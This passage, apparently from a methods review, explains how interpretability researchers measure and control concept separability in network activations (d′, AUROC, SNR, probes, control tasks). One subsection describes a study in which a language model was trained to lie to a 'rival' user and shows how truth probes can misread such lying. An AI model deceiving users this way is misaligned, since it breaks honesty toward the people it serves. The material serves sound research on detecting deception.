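$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12 (v_+ + v_-)}}.$$

In the two-coordinate layer from the previous section, the gap and the variance along the difference of means, (1, 0), are both 1, so d′ is 1. Along the discriminant, (1, −0.8), the gap is still 1, but the variance is 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.64 = 0.36, so d′ is 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

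If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d′ determines the other metrics. The AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. This gives 0.76 along (1, 0) and 0.88 along (1, −0.8). On a balanced test set, a threshold halfway between the averages has an accuracy of $\Phi(d'/2)$, or 69 and 80 per cent for the same two directions. These conversions fail when the scores are not bell-shaped, because d′ uses only the averages and variances. A few extreme scores, which are common when scoring single tokens, can inflate the variance and lower d′ but barely change the AUROC.

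*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also computes two metrics that make no assumption about the shape of the curves. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the shares of the two groups that fall below the threshold. The *overlap coefficient* is the area under both density curves. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0.38 and the overlap coefficient is 0.62 along (1, 0) in the two-coordinate layer.

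*Fisher's criterion* is the squared gap between the average scores divided by the variance within the groups. For a direction $w$ and the within-class covariance $S$,

$$J(w) = \frac{\left(w\cdot(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\right)^2}{w^\top S\, w}.$$

When $S$ is the average of the two groups' covariances, $J(w)$ equals d′ squared. The linear discriminant is the direction that maximizes it, and the maximum is $(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top S^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$, about 2.78 here. Unlike $J(w)$ or d′ for a chosen direction, this maximum measures the layer as a whole. But computing the maximum, like computing the discriminant, requires the inverse of $S$, which takes many examples to estimate.

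The discriminant separates better here, but (1, 0) is the cleaner direction because it is the concept's pattern. The discriminant's advantage also depends on the correlation staying the same. If the two coordinates were uncorrelated in new photographs, d′ along (1, −0.8) would fall to 0.78 and the AUROC to 0.71, below the AUROC of 0.76 for the difference of means.

A low score along one direction therefore doesn't show that the layer lacks the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* shows a case where the groups overlap considerably along the difference of means, although a linear classifier separates them fairly well. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) found a similar gap in a vision network trained to recognize individual animals. In the second half of the network, logistic regression and a support vector machine gave almost identical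 AUROCs and nearly parallel directions for an animal's sex and age. Changing the strength of the penalty moved the AUROC by only 0.008 on average. The difference of means did much worse, never exceeding 0.77 for sex, so using it alone would have underestimated how well every layer separates the concept.

### Why only held-out figures count

With enough dimensions, a linear classifier can separate any training set. Suppose an analyst has 100 activation vectors of length 4,096 and wants a weight vector that scores each positive example exactly +1 and each negative example −1. This gives 100 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If the activation vectors are linearly independent, a solution exists for every possible assignment of labels, so training accuracy can reach 100 per cent even with random labels. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that, for points in general position with random labels, the probability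 of perfect separation is one half when the number of points is twice the number of adjustable weights. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a threshold, that is 8,194 examples.

*RAPTOR* (2026), a study of logistic probes, tested whether a linear classifier could fit a small training set without error for each pairing of six text datasets and 28 layers. The classifier could do so in 152 of the 168 cases. The optimizer did not always converge, so some of the other 16 may also have been separable.

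The same problem affects d′ when the analyst computes the direction and the metric from the same examples. If positives and negatives come from the same distribution, with independent noise of variance 1 in each of $D$ dimensions, the averages of $n$ positives and $n$ negatives will still differ by a random vector of length about $\sqrt{2D/n}$. Along that vector, the training examples have a d′ of about $\sqrt{2D/n}$, while new examples have a d′ of about zero. With 4,096 dimensions and 250 examples per side, this spurious d′ is 5.7. In real activations, most of the variation lies along far fewer directions, which reduces the effect. If the variation were spread evenly over 50 directions, the spurious d′ would be about 0.6.

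This matters in practice because *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) both compute d′ on the activations that produced the direction. The first uses 250 pairs in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. The two examples in each pair share a prompt, so much of the noise cancels and the inflation is presumably smaller than in the calculation above. These values still aren't comparable with a d′ from held-out examples.

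### Metrics for the whole cloud

Several metrics skip the choice of a direction and compare the two clouds of activation vectors directly. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use the *signal-to-noise ratio*

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)},$$

where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of all coordinates within a group. It equals the percentage by which the average squared distance between a positive and a negative exceeds the average squared distance between two members of the same group. In the two-coordinate layer these distances are 5 and 4, so the ratio is 1/4, or 0.25.

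The SNR also determines how many examples are needed to estimate a stable direction, because the noise constant $c$ in the previous section's formula for the cosine between two estimates is 1/SNR. For Scherbakov and colleagues' stories, $c$ was 10.6, which gives an SNR of about 0.09. The relationship between SNR and stability helps to explain a result from Bhattarai and Alhanai's experiments on synthetic activations with a known true direction. Across 6,000 runs, the rank correlation between the SNR and the cosine of the estimated direction with the true one was 0.91.

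Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, uses a closely related *normalised centroid distance* to follow concepts through the layers of language models:

$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)\right)}}.$$

Here $l$ is the layer and $S(l)$ is the square root of twice the SNR, so $S(l)$ and the SNR always rank layers in the same order. Henry divides by the spread because the raw distance between averages is misleading when some layers have more variance than others. He avoids Fisher's criterion because it requires inverting a covariance matrix. As a result, he points out, two layers with the same $S(l)$ can differ in how well the best possible classifier separates the classes, especially when a few coordinates account for most of the variance.

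The SNR and $S(l)$ are above zero even for a concept that the layer doesn't represent, because two sample averages always differ a little. With $n$ independent examples per side, the SNR for such a concept is about $1/n$ and $S(l)$ is about $\sqrt{2/n}$. With 250 examples per side, $S(l)$ is about 0.09, and using matched pairs lowers it.

The SNR also depends on the units of the coordinates. Multiplying coordinate 2 by ten cuts the SNR of the two-coordinate layer from 0.25 to about 0.005 without affecting the best classifier's accuracy. Any linear map that loses no information, with or without a shift, preserves linear separability. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-sided metric that such maps also leave unchanged. Among the half-spaces that contain every positive, the metric finds the one with the fewest negatives.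 The score is 1 minus the number of those negatives divided by the number of positives. If the best half-space around 100 dog photographs also contains 30 photographs without dogs, the score is 0.7. Swapping the positives and negatives generally changes the score. The metric suits a detector that must not miss anything, but one mislabelled positive can change the score a lot, and the score is 1 for any small training set in a wide layer.

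*Jensen–Shannon separability*, from Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, looks at each neuron separately. For neuron $j$ and $k$ concepts, let $f_{ij}$ be the distribution of the neuron's activations on concept $i$, $M_j$ the average of these distributions, and $H$ the entropy in bits. Then

$$D_j = \sqrt{\frac{H(M_j) - \frac1k \sum_i H(f_{ij})}{\log_2 k}},$$

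and the layer's score is the average of $D_j$ over all neurons. It runs from 0, when every neuron responds identically to every concept, to 1. Because it compares whole distributions, it registers differences in spread or shape that d′ misses, but it needs enough examples to estimate a curve for every neuron and concept. On a set of news articles in four categories, neurons in the language model Gemma-2-2B scored 0.366 and the latents of two sparse autoencoders 0.650 and 0.709. Part of the increase may come from a convention that gives the maximum score to any neuron whose activations all belong to one concept, since a latent that rarely fires meets this condition easily. The average also says nothing about concepts that lie along directions involving many neurons.

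*Manifold capacity* represents each group by the smallest convex region that contains all its activation vectors. Bhattarai and Alhanai define it as $2/N_{\text{crit}}$, where $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions in which a hyperplane can still, with high probability, separate the two regions after a random projection. For example, compact, distant regions may need only 20 dimensions, which gives a capacity of 0.1, while tangled ones may need 200, which gives 0.01. The metric accounts for the shape of the regions, but it requires many random projections and gives no direction to use afterwards. Under this definition, it also has no value when the two regions overlap in the full space, as they would for any sizeable sample from the two-coordinate layer.

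The next table scores that layer twice, once with the correlation of 0.8 and once with uncorrelated coordinates.

| Metric | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| d′ along (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC along (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| d′ along (1, −0.8) | 1.67 | 0.78 |
| AUROC along (1, −0.8) | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Best AUROC of any direction | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Maximum of Fisher's criterion | 2.78 | 1.00 |
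| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Normalised centroid distance S(l) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Jensen–Shannon separability | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A linear classifier can do considerably better in the first case, but the last three metrics have the same values in both. The SNR and $S(l)$ sum variances and ignore correlations, and Jensen–Shannon separability averages the scores for coordinate 1 (0.40) and coordinate 2 (0).

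Henry supplements $S(l)$ with a measure he calls *coherence*, the share of total variance along the first principal component of all the activations together. He takes high values of both as confirmation that this component is also the direction that separates the groups. This can be wrong, as in the two-coordinate layer, where the correlation raises coherence from 0.56 to 0.86 and leaves $S(l)$ at 0.71, but the first principal component is mostly brightness.

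### Scores at the ceiling

Accuracy and AUROC can't exceed 1, and in large models they often come close to it. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, trained probes on a language model for code, OpenCoder-1.5B, to distinguish a Python construct such as a `for` loop from the same word in another role, for example inside a comment. The test folds held out whole families of prompts, and probes with shuffled labels scored 0.50, which is chance. The median accuracy over 164 constructs was 0.653 in an untrained copy of the model, 0.998 at the first training checkpoint and 0.999 at the last. At each trained checkpoint examined, 145 to 148 constructs scored at least 0.99. These scores are too close together to rank constructs, layers or checkpoints, and AUROC had the same problem.

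A metric without an upper limit can still vary when AUROC is close to 1. For example, a d′ of 5 and a d′ of 10 both correspond to an AUROC that rounds to 1.000. The median margin by which Wilam's probes separated the two groups was 13.8 early in training, 16.5 later and 14.8 at the end. But once the groups no longer overlap, it isn't obvious that a wider margin has any practical benefit. Harder examples may be more informative than a finer metric, although scores in Wilam's tests also reached the ceiling on a harder contrast between two uses of the same word.

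### Decodable but barely expressed in distances

A concept can be easy to decode and still have almost no effect on which activation vectors lie close together. Suppose a layer has 100 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within the groups, and the group averages differ by 4 in one coordinate only. Along that coordinate, d′ is 4 and the AUROC is 0.998. But the average squared distance is 200 between two members of the same group and 216 between members of different groups, so members of different groups are only about 4 per cent further apart. The SNR is 0.08. This matters for systems that use the distances themselves, such as search engines and clustering tools that compare texts by the cosine similarity between their *embeddings*, the vectors that a model produces for whole texts.

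Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, compared two measures of how well eleven text-embedding models released between 2021 and 2026 separate positive from negative sentences. For each model he trained a linear probe to classify sentiment, and he computed the margin in cosine similarity, which is the average similarity of sentences with the same sentiment minus that of sentences with opposite sentiments. On film reviews the best probe, on Qwen3-Embedding-4B, was 91.3 per cent accurate. The margin was between 0.003 and 0.064 in every model, and it was not clearly larger in newer or larger models. When he used Qwen3-Embedding-4B to rank sentences by similarity to a given one, the ranking scored 64.3 on mean average precision, which measures how consistently sentences with the same sentiment come first. A random ranking would score about 50.

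Moghadasi's explanation is that sentiment accounts for only a small part of the variance. In the four models for which he gives a figure, the direction between the two group averages accounted for 2.4 to 6.7 per cent of the variance, close to the 5 per cent in the 100-coordinate example. He suspects this is because the training objective rewards models for placing texts on the same topic together, and "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" have the same topic.

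To check that the frozen embeddings already contained the sentiment information, he trained a small network on top of each one to bring sentences with the same sentiment together. For Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the margin rose from 0.029 to 0.393 and mean average precision from 64.3 to 90.3, but probe accuracy rose only from 91.3 to 92.9. But in the three models he tested, the new vectors scored 38 to 41 points lower than the originals on a benchmark of general sentence similarity.

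Emotions also followed this pattern. Probes that sorted texts into six emotions beat always guessing the most common one by 35.6 percentage points in one model, but the cosine margin was at most 0.017 in the three models Moghadasi tested. Topic had a margin of only 0.02 to 0.08, although these models handle it well in everyday search, so a small margin alone doesn't prove that a concept has no influence on search results. Moghadasi acknowledges that the margin depends on how widely a model spreads its vectors and recommends reading it together with retrieval scores. His probes could hardly detect offensive language and hate speech, so for these two attributes a margin near zero means the information is missing, not that cosine distance fails to capture it.

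Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, also found that distances barely separate hate speech from other text. Using the language models GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large, they divided the average distance between two groups of sentences by the average distance within a group, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. For sentences about computer science and sentences from Shakespeare, the ratios in the two models were 1.41 and 1.49. For 100 hateful and 100 other tweets, the ratio was 1.01 in both models.

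Ponde and colleagues then compared the covariances of the two sets of tweets, since groups with the same average can still spread differently. Shuffled labels produced a difference as large as the real one in 2.5 per cent of trials for GPT-OSS-20B and 13 per cent for BERT-large, so there is weak evidence of a difference in GPT-OSS-20B only. A direction could still separate the tweets well at the ratio of 1.01, which they interpret as a collapse of the distinction inside the models. In the 100-coordinate example, the same kind of ratio would be about 1.04, with an AUROC of 0.998.

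A linear probe can also separate classes in data that contain no clusters. For example, if activation vectors fill a square evenly and the label depends only on whether a point lies in the left half, a probe can classify every point correctly. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), which compares probe accuracy with how well clusters match the true classes in image networks, likewise notes that a probe can use labels to divide data of uniform density. Probe accuracy is therefore the better measure of how well dogs can be detected, while clusters or distances are better for testing whether the network itself groups dogs together.

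### Testing candidate metrics with self-organising maps

Choosing among metrics would be easier with a test case where the right answer is known, and d'Aquin (2023) tried to construct one in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*. A *self-organising map* is a grid of units that learns to place similar activation vectors in the same area. He trained one 15-by-15 map per layer on the whole dataset, and recorded how often each unit was the best match for examples of a given concept and for the dataset overall.

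He then compared four measures of how strongly a layer represents a concept. The first was the inverse of the entropy of the concept's frequencies, which is high when the concept's examples are concentrated in a few units. The second was the best F-measure of any single unit, which combines how many of the concept's examples map to that unit with how few other examples do. The third was the cosine distance between the concept's map and the map of the whole dataset. The fourth was the relative entropy between the two maps, which measures how surprising the concept's map would be to someone who expected the dataset's map.

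The test case was a small network that read painters' biographies and predicted whether a major museum displayed their work. d'Aquin assumed that, for the two classes the network predicts, a good measure should rise towards the output and behave alike for both. Only relative entropy met both requirements, with values between 0.039 and 0.52. It broadly met them again in a larger network that estimated age from photographs.

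The test can rule out an erratic measure, but it favours measures that rise with depth, and many concepts other than the output classes may well be clearest in the middle of a network. Relative entropy also depends on the number of examples. The map has 225 units, so a random sample of 151 painters, the number of French painters in the dataset, leaves many units empty. If the painters in the full dataset were spread evenly over the map, such a sample would have a relative entropy of about 0.8 by chance, more than the largest value for the output classes. This bias is a problem when d'Aquin ranks artistic movements, some with little more than 20 painters. It is smaller when he compares layers for one movement, because the number of painters stays the same.

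## High separation from the wrong feature, and the controls that expose it

A direction can have a high accuracy, AUROC and d′ and still respond to the wrong feature, like the dog probe that tracked grass.

### A probe trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues built probes of this kind on purpose, to find out how accurate they could be. They used activations from a late layer of ResNet50 and 148 object concepts, such as dog, car and building. For each concept they took four steps:

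1. They trained an ordinary logistic regression probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. They ran this probe on more images without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing it.
3. They trained a new probe to separate these 50 false positives from the original 50 negatives.
4. They tested both probes on the same 100 new images with the object and 100 without it.

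The false-positive probe's training set contained no images of the object. Averaged over the concepts, the probe still classified 74 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probe and 50 per cent for guessing. The two probes' directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms.

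The experiment shows that a probe trained without any examples of its concept can still reach a respectable accuracy. It doesn't show how much of the ordinary probe's accuracy comes from correlates, because the second probe was trained on images selected with the ordinary probe. Training a new probe on images that score high along a direction will produce a similar direction, even if the images scored high partly by chance. Some false positives may also share real parts of the concept, as a cow shares four legs with a horse.

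The cosine of 0.62 is weaker evidence than the accuracy because both probes used the same negatives. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the averages of three unrelated, equally noisy sets of activations, then $a - c$ and $b - c$ have a cosine of about 0.5 because they share $c$. The probes here are classifiers, not differences of means, but shared negatives raise the cosine between their directions in a similar way.

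Changing the backgrounds tests more directly whether a probe relies on correlates. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random images that did not contain the concept, and called the resulting accuracy *hard accuracy*. The ordinary probe's accuracy fell from 83 to 55 per cent, and that of the difference of means fell from 80 to 54. A probe trained to match the object's outline was less accurate on normal images, at 63 per cent, but fell only to 59. Pasted objects may look unnatural to the network, which could explain part of the drop, but the outline-trained probe was tested on the same images and its accuracy fell much less.

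### Perfect aliasing

Some real photographs show dogs indoors, so a probe with enough examples can learn that grass isn't necessary. But a probe can't learn to tell two features apart if their labels match on every training example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this *perfect aliasing* and studies it in a simple game. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

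| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

An analyst who wants a lie detector might train a truth probe on the ally trials, where the model is honest. But the labels "secret bit" and "prescribed answer" are identical on those trials, so training on either one produces the same probe, and every separation metric on ally trials, including held-out ones, has the same value for both. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the secret bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

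Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival on every trial. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival trials, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The first result alone could be mistaken for evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it. The ally-trained probe had learned something closer to the prescribed answer, for which its AUROC was 0.994. The comparison between the probes isn't perfectly clean because the mixed training set was about twice as large. The successful probe may also be detecting a copy of the bit stated in the prompt.

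The labels don't determine which of the two readings a probe will follow. In two other models, the ally-trained probe had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the secret bit on rival trials, even though these models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on one version of the prompt with one carried over from another version. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on rival trials their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986.

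This also complicates comparisons between prompts or training checkpoints. Across 14 versions of the prompt, probes retrained for each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Most of the apparent change therefore came from the probes, not the model. Jayabahu recommends reporting AUROCs for both kinds of probe, since a fixed probe can fail too. When Jayabahu reused a fixed probe on a task where the model had to work out the bit, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

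Partial overlap between two labels does less damage. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how often two of the labels, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. The probes' scores tracked the right concepts about equally well when the correlation in the training data was 0.5 or lower, and less well above that. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, although in theory a couple of examples where the concepts differ can be enough to separate them.

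### Weak and strong decodability

Bhardwaj and colleagues give names to the two levels of evidence. A concept is *weakly decodable* from a layer if a linear probe predicts it on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. It is *strongly decodable* if the same probe, without retraining, still predicts it after a change to the inputs that determine the concept. If $\varphi$ is the probe, $\mathcal{T}$ the change, $\zeta(x)$ the true value of the concept for input $x$, and $z(x)$ the activation vector, the test is whether

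$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}\big(\varphi(z(\mathcal{T}(x_k))),\; \zeta(\mathcal{T}(x_k))\big)$$

is small, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the prediction error. For a probe that predicts the height of the object named in an instruction, the change might replace "pick up the red mug" with "pick up the blue bowl". A probe that always gives the height of the mug passes the weak test if every training instruction mentions the mug, and fails the strong one.

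Their first robot probe ignored swapped instructions, so it failed the strong test. They retrained it with swapped instructions labelled as "the whole task remains", because the robot was making no progress on the new instruction. The retrained probe gave values near 1 for these instructions and followed progress normally for the original ones. But a probe that only detected a mismatch between instruction and images, and otherwise relied on vision, would do the same. Strong decodability is always relative to the changes tested, and it is less convincing if the training set included the same kind of change.

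### A checklist of controls

Each of the following controls tests a different innocent explanation for a high score, so passing one says little about the others.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Control task with random labels | The probe is flexible enough to fit almost any labels |
| Description length | The probe needed a complicated rule or a great deal of data |
| Randomly initialized network | Any network of this shape would preserve the information |
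| Layer-0 or input-only baseline | The label can be read directly from the words or pixels |
| Matched negatives | The probe separates topics, styles or backgrounds |
| Neighbouring concepts | The direction responds to a related or broader concept |
| Counterfactual edits | The score depends on a particular correlate |
| Other datasets | The probe works only where the training correlations hold |

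### Whether the probe did the work

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, and worried that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself. To test this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5.

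Selectivity could also reverse the ranking of layers by accuracy. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher linear-probe accuracy than its second, 97.2 against 96.6, but the second had higher selectivity, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe used it as a shortcut.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes this design because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task. The best possible model for the control task therefore just memorizes each word's tag, which may make the task too unlike the real one to be a fair baseline.

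Researchers still use the original form for word-level labels, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). For labels that apply to a whole text, they often shuffle the labels among the examples instead. If the shuffling is independent for every example, any probe, however flexible, will score at chance on new examples because there is no pattern to carry over from training. This control can reveal evaluation mistakes, such as choosing the best layer on the test set, but it reveals little about memorization.

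A more useful control removes the concept but keeps the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by recognizing the position. The researchers trained one control probe on a random label fixed for each position, and another on the real labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone doesn't explain their performance.

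High selectivity can come from a correlate of the concept, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to the correlate as thoroughly as their link to the concept. Barez and colleagues are therefore too generous in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property itself. For example, at the layer where Bhardwaj and colleagues first trained their robot probe, the gap between true and shuffled labels was large even for flexible probes, but the linear probe hardly responded to the instruction.

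*Description length* measures how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that one person has the activations and the labels, and must send the labels to another person who has only the activations. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits the message needs. In the version called *online coding*, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and both people retrain the probe after each block to help encode the next. For $n$ examples in $K$ classes, with blocks ending at $t_1 < \dots < t_S = n$, the length is

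$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Take 1,000 reviews with two possible labels. The first 100 labels cost 100 bits. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 cost 0.152 bits each, for a total of 237 bits. Random labels would cost at least 1,000 bits on average.

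Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo's word embeddings, using a network with two hidden layers as the probe. Accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7), but the description length, measured with an online code, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length does not help when the probe detects a correlated feature instead of the intended one. If images of dogs usually contain grass, for example, grass may be easier to detect and so have the shorter code.

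### Whether the network did the work

A randomly initialized network has learned nothing, but its outputs can still preserve a lot of information about its inputs. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word representations through an untrained network, and a probe on the output reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, almost as high as the 96.6 for ELMo's second layer. The probe on the untrained network was less selective (20.6 against 31.4), which suggests that it relied more on recognizing words. Voita and Titov found a similar pattern on a related set of tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, accuracy at ELMo's first layer was 97.8 per cent with trained weights and 95.7 with random ones. The variational code, their other estimate of description length, was 209 kilobits with trained weights and 273 with random ones.

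The untrained-network baseline is more informative when the probe is tested on examples that differ from those it was trained on. In Wilam's tests on code, which held out whole families of prompts, the untrained network did far worse than the trained one, so training evidently accounted for most of the probe's success. If an untrained network also scores high, the evaluator can't credit the trained network's score to training, though the trained network may still represent the concept.

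Vision researchers use random directions for a similar purpose. A *concept bottleneck model* classifies images from a list of concept scores instead of the full activations. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones and got about the same accuracy as standard models with a similar number of concepts. With enough random directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. High accuracy on the final task is therefore no evidence that any of the directions has the meaning its label suggests.

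In a language model, the layer-0 baseline is a probe on the token embeddings, before any attention module or MLP has run. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, trained probes for positive and negative sentiment on every layer of Gemma 3 1B. Accuracy was 100 per cent at layer 0, although none of the sentiment words in the test set had appeared in training. Words like "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings, so holding out words doesn't stop a probe from relying on the token embeddings.

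Leung then made the label depend on a combination of two words, so that "wonderful" and "not terrible" were positive while "terrible" and "not wonderful" were negative. No score that adds a fixed amount for each word can get all four right, because "not" would have to lower the score to turn "wonderful" negative and raise it to turn "terrible" positive. Accuracy rose from 50 per cent, which is chance, at layer 0 to 100 per cent by layer 8. The tests used only 48 and 64 held-out prompts, but the contrast is large enough to be convincing.

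Jayabahu used the same idea to check whether a probe was reading a copy of the prompt. When the prompt stated the secret bit, a probe could read it by layer 4 of Gemma-2-9B. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities under a stated rule, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000. For text, an input-only baseline can be even simpler than a layer-0 probe. The word-frequency scorer of Scherbakov and colleagues, for example, had a median AUROC of 0.986. When such a baseline is strong, good separation at layer 20 is no evidence that the model computed anything between the input and layer 20, although this doesn't invalidate the detector.

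### Whether the direction responds to a correlate

*Matched negatives* remove a correlate from the training data. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest adding images like their false positives to the training set under the correct label, where they would serve as difficult negatives. Klein varied the match directly by choosing positive and negative reviews for training so that a second attribute agreed with the label 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the time. One attribute was the use of first-person words like "I" and "my", which is almost unrelated to sentiment in natural reviews. With 90 per cent agreement, adding or removing a first-person reference typically moved the sentiment score by 12 to 17 per cent of the gap between positive and negative reviews. Negation, which really is more common in negative reviews, produced a shift of only 5 to 6 per cent at the same level of agreement. In these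 tests, the correlation in the training set mattered more than the correlation in natural reviews.

With 50 per cent agreement, most of these systematic shifts disappeared. In the restaurant reviews, however, the directions for food and service had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83 even when Klein measured the food direction among reviews with the same opinion of the service, so a difference of means for service will respond to food however well the analyst balances the training examples.

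Testing probes on *neighbouring concepts* can reveal this kind of overlap. The evaluator scores examples labelled for several concepts and checks that each probe is accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others. Mueller and colleagues' probes for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area passed this test. The concepts must not be correlated in the test examples, because a perfect sentiment probe will appear to detect science if the positive sentences are mostly about science. Passing with four very different concepts is also weak evidence that probes can separate close ones, such as warmth and empathy, so the evaluator should choose the neighbours most likely to be confused with the target concept.

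*Counterfactual edits* change one attribute of an input and leave the rest alone. For an edit that changes only a nuisance attribute $N$, Klein measures

$$\mathrm{CF}_N = \frac{\text{average change in the score after the edit}}{\text{average score of positives} - \text{average score of negatives}}.$$

A value of 0 means the edits have no net effect, and a value of 1 means they move the score as far as a change of class would. For the mixed score T + 0.5N in the earlier restaurant example, the value is 0.5. Changes in opposite directions can cancel, so Klein also averages their absolute sizes. For probes trained on balanced restaurant reviews, the median was 0.25 with absolute sizes and 0.07 with signed changes.

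Edits can change more than the evaluator intends. Klein had two language models judge every pair of texts and kept only those in which the concept had stayed the same, which was 41 per cent of the pairs for the food and service reviews. Klein's placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, moved the scores by a median of only 1 to 6 per cent of the gap. Even so, two language models judged that 12 to 22 per cent of the accepted negation edits had altered the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text.

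Another test takes less work because it needs no edits. The evaluator computes AUROC only on examples where the concept and the nuisance disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticize the food, or the reverse. In Qwen2.5-7B, the service probes with almost the best overall AUROC, 0.966, had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.69 on these reviews. But this test can miss a score that mixes the concept with the nuisance. For example, if T is service and N is food, the score T + 0.5N is 1 for good service with bad food and 0.5 for the reverse, so it ranks every pair correctly. Editing the food sentence reveals the mixture. A score that tracks only the nuisance, with its sign reversed, would also pass the AUROC test.

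Overall accuracy also does not predict how a probe will do on such tests. Across Klein's settings, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity to the nuisance ranged from −0.61 to +0.38.

### Whether the direction works on other datasets

A probe may rely on correlates that nobody anticipated, and testing it on data from another source can reveal them. An early large test, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, trained about 1,500 truth probes on 18 datasets in Llama-2-13b-chat. Of the probes from middle and late layers, 36 per cent reached more than 80 per cent of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the new dataset. This threshold is lenient, because if the best probe is 70 per cent accurate, another probe can pass with an accuracy just over 56 per cent.

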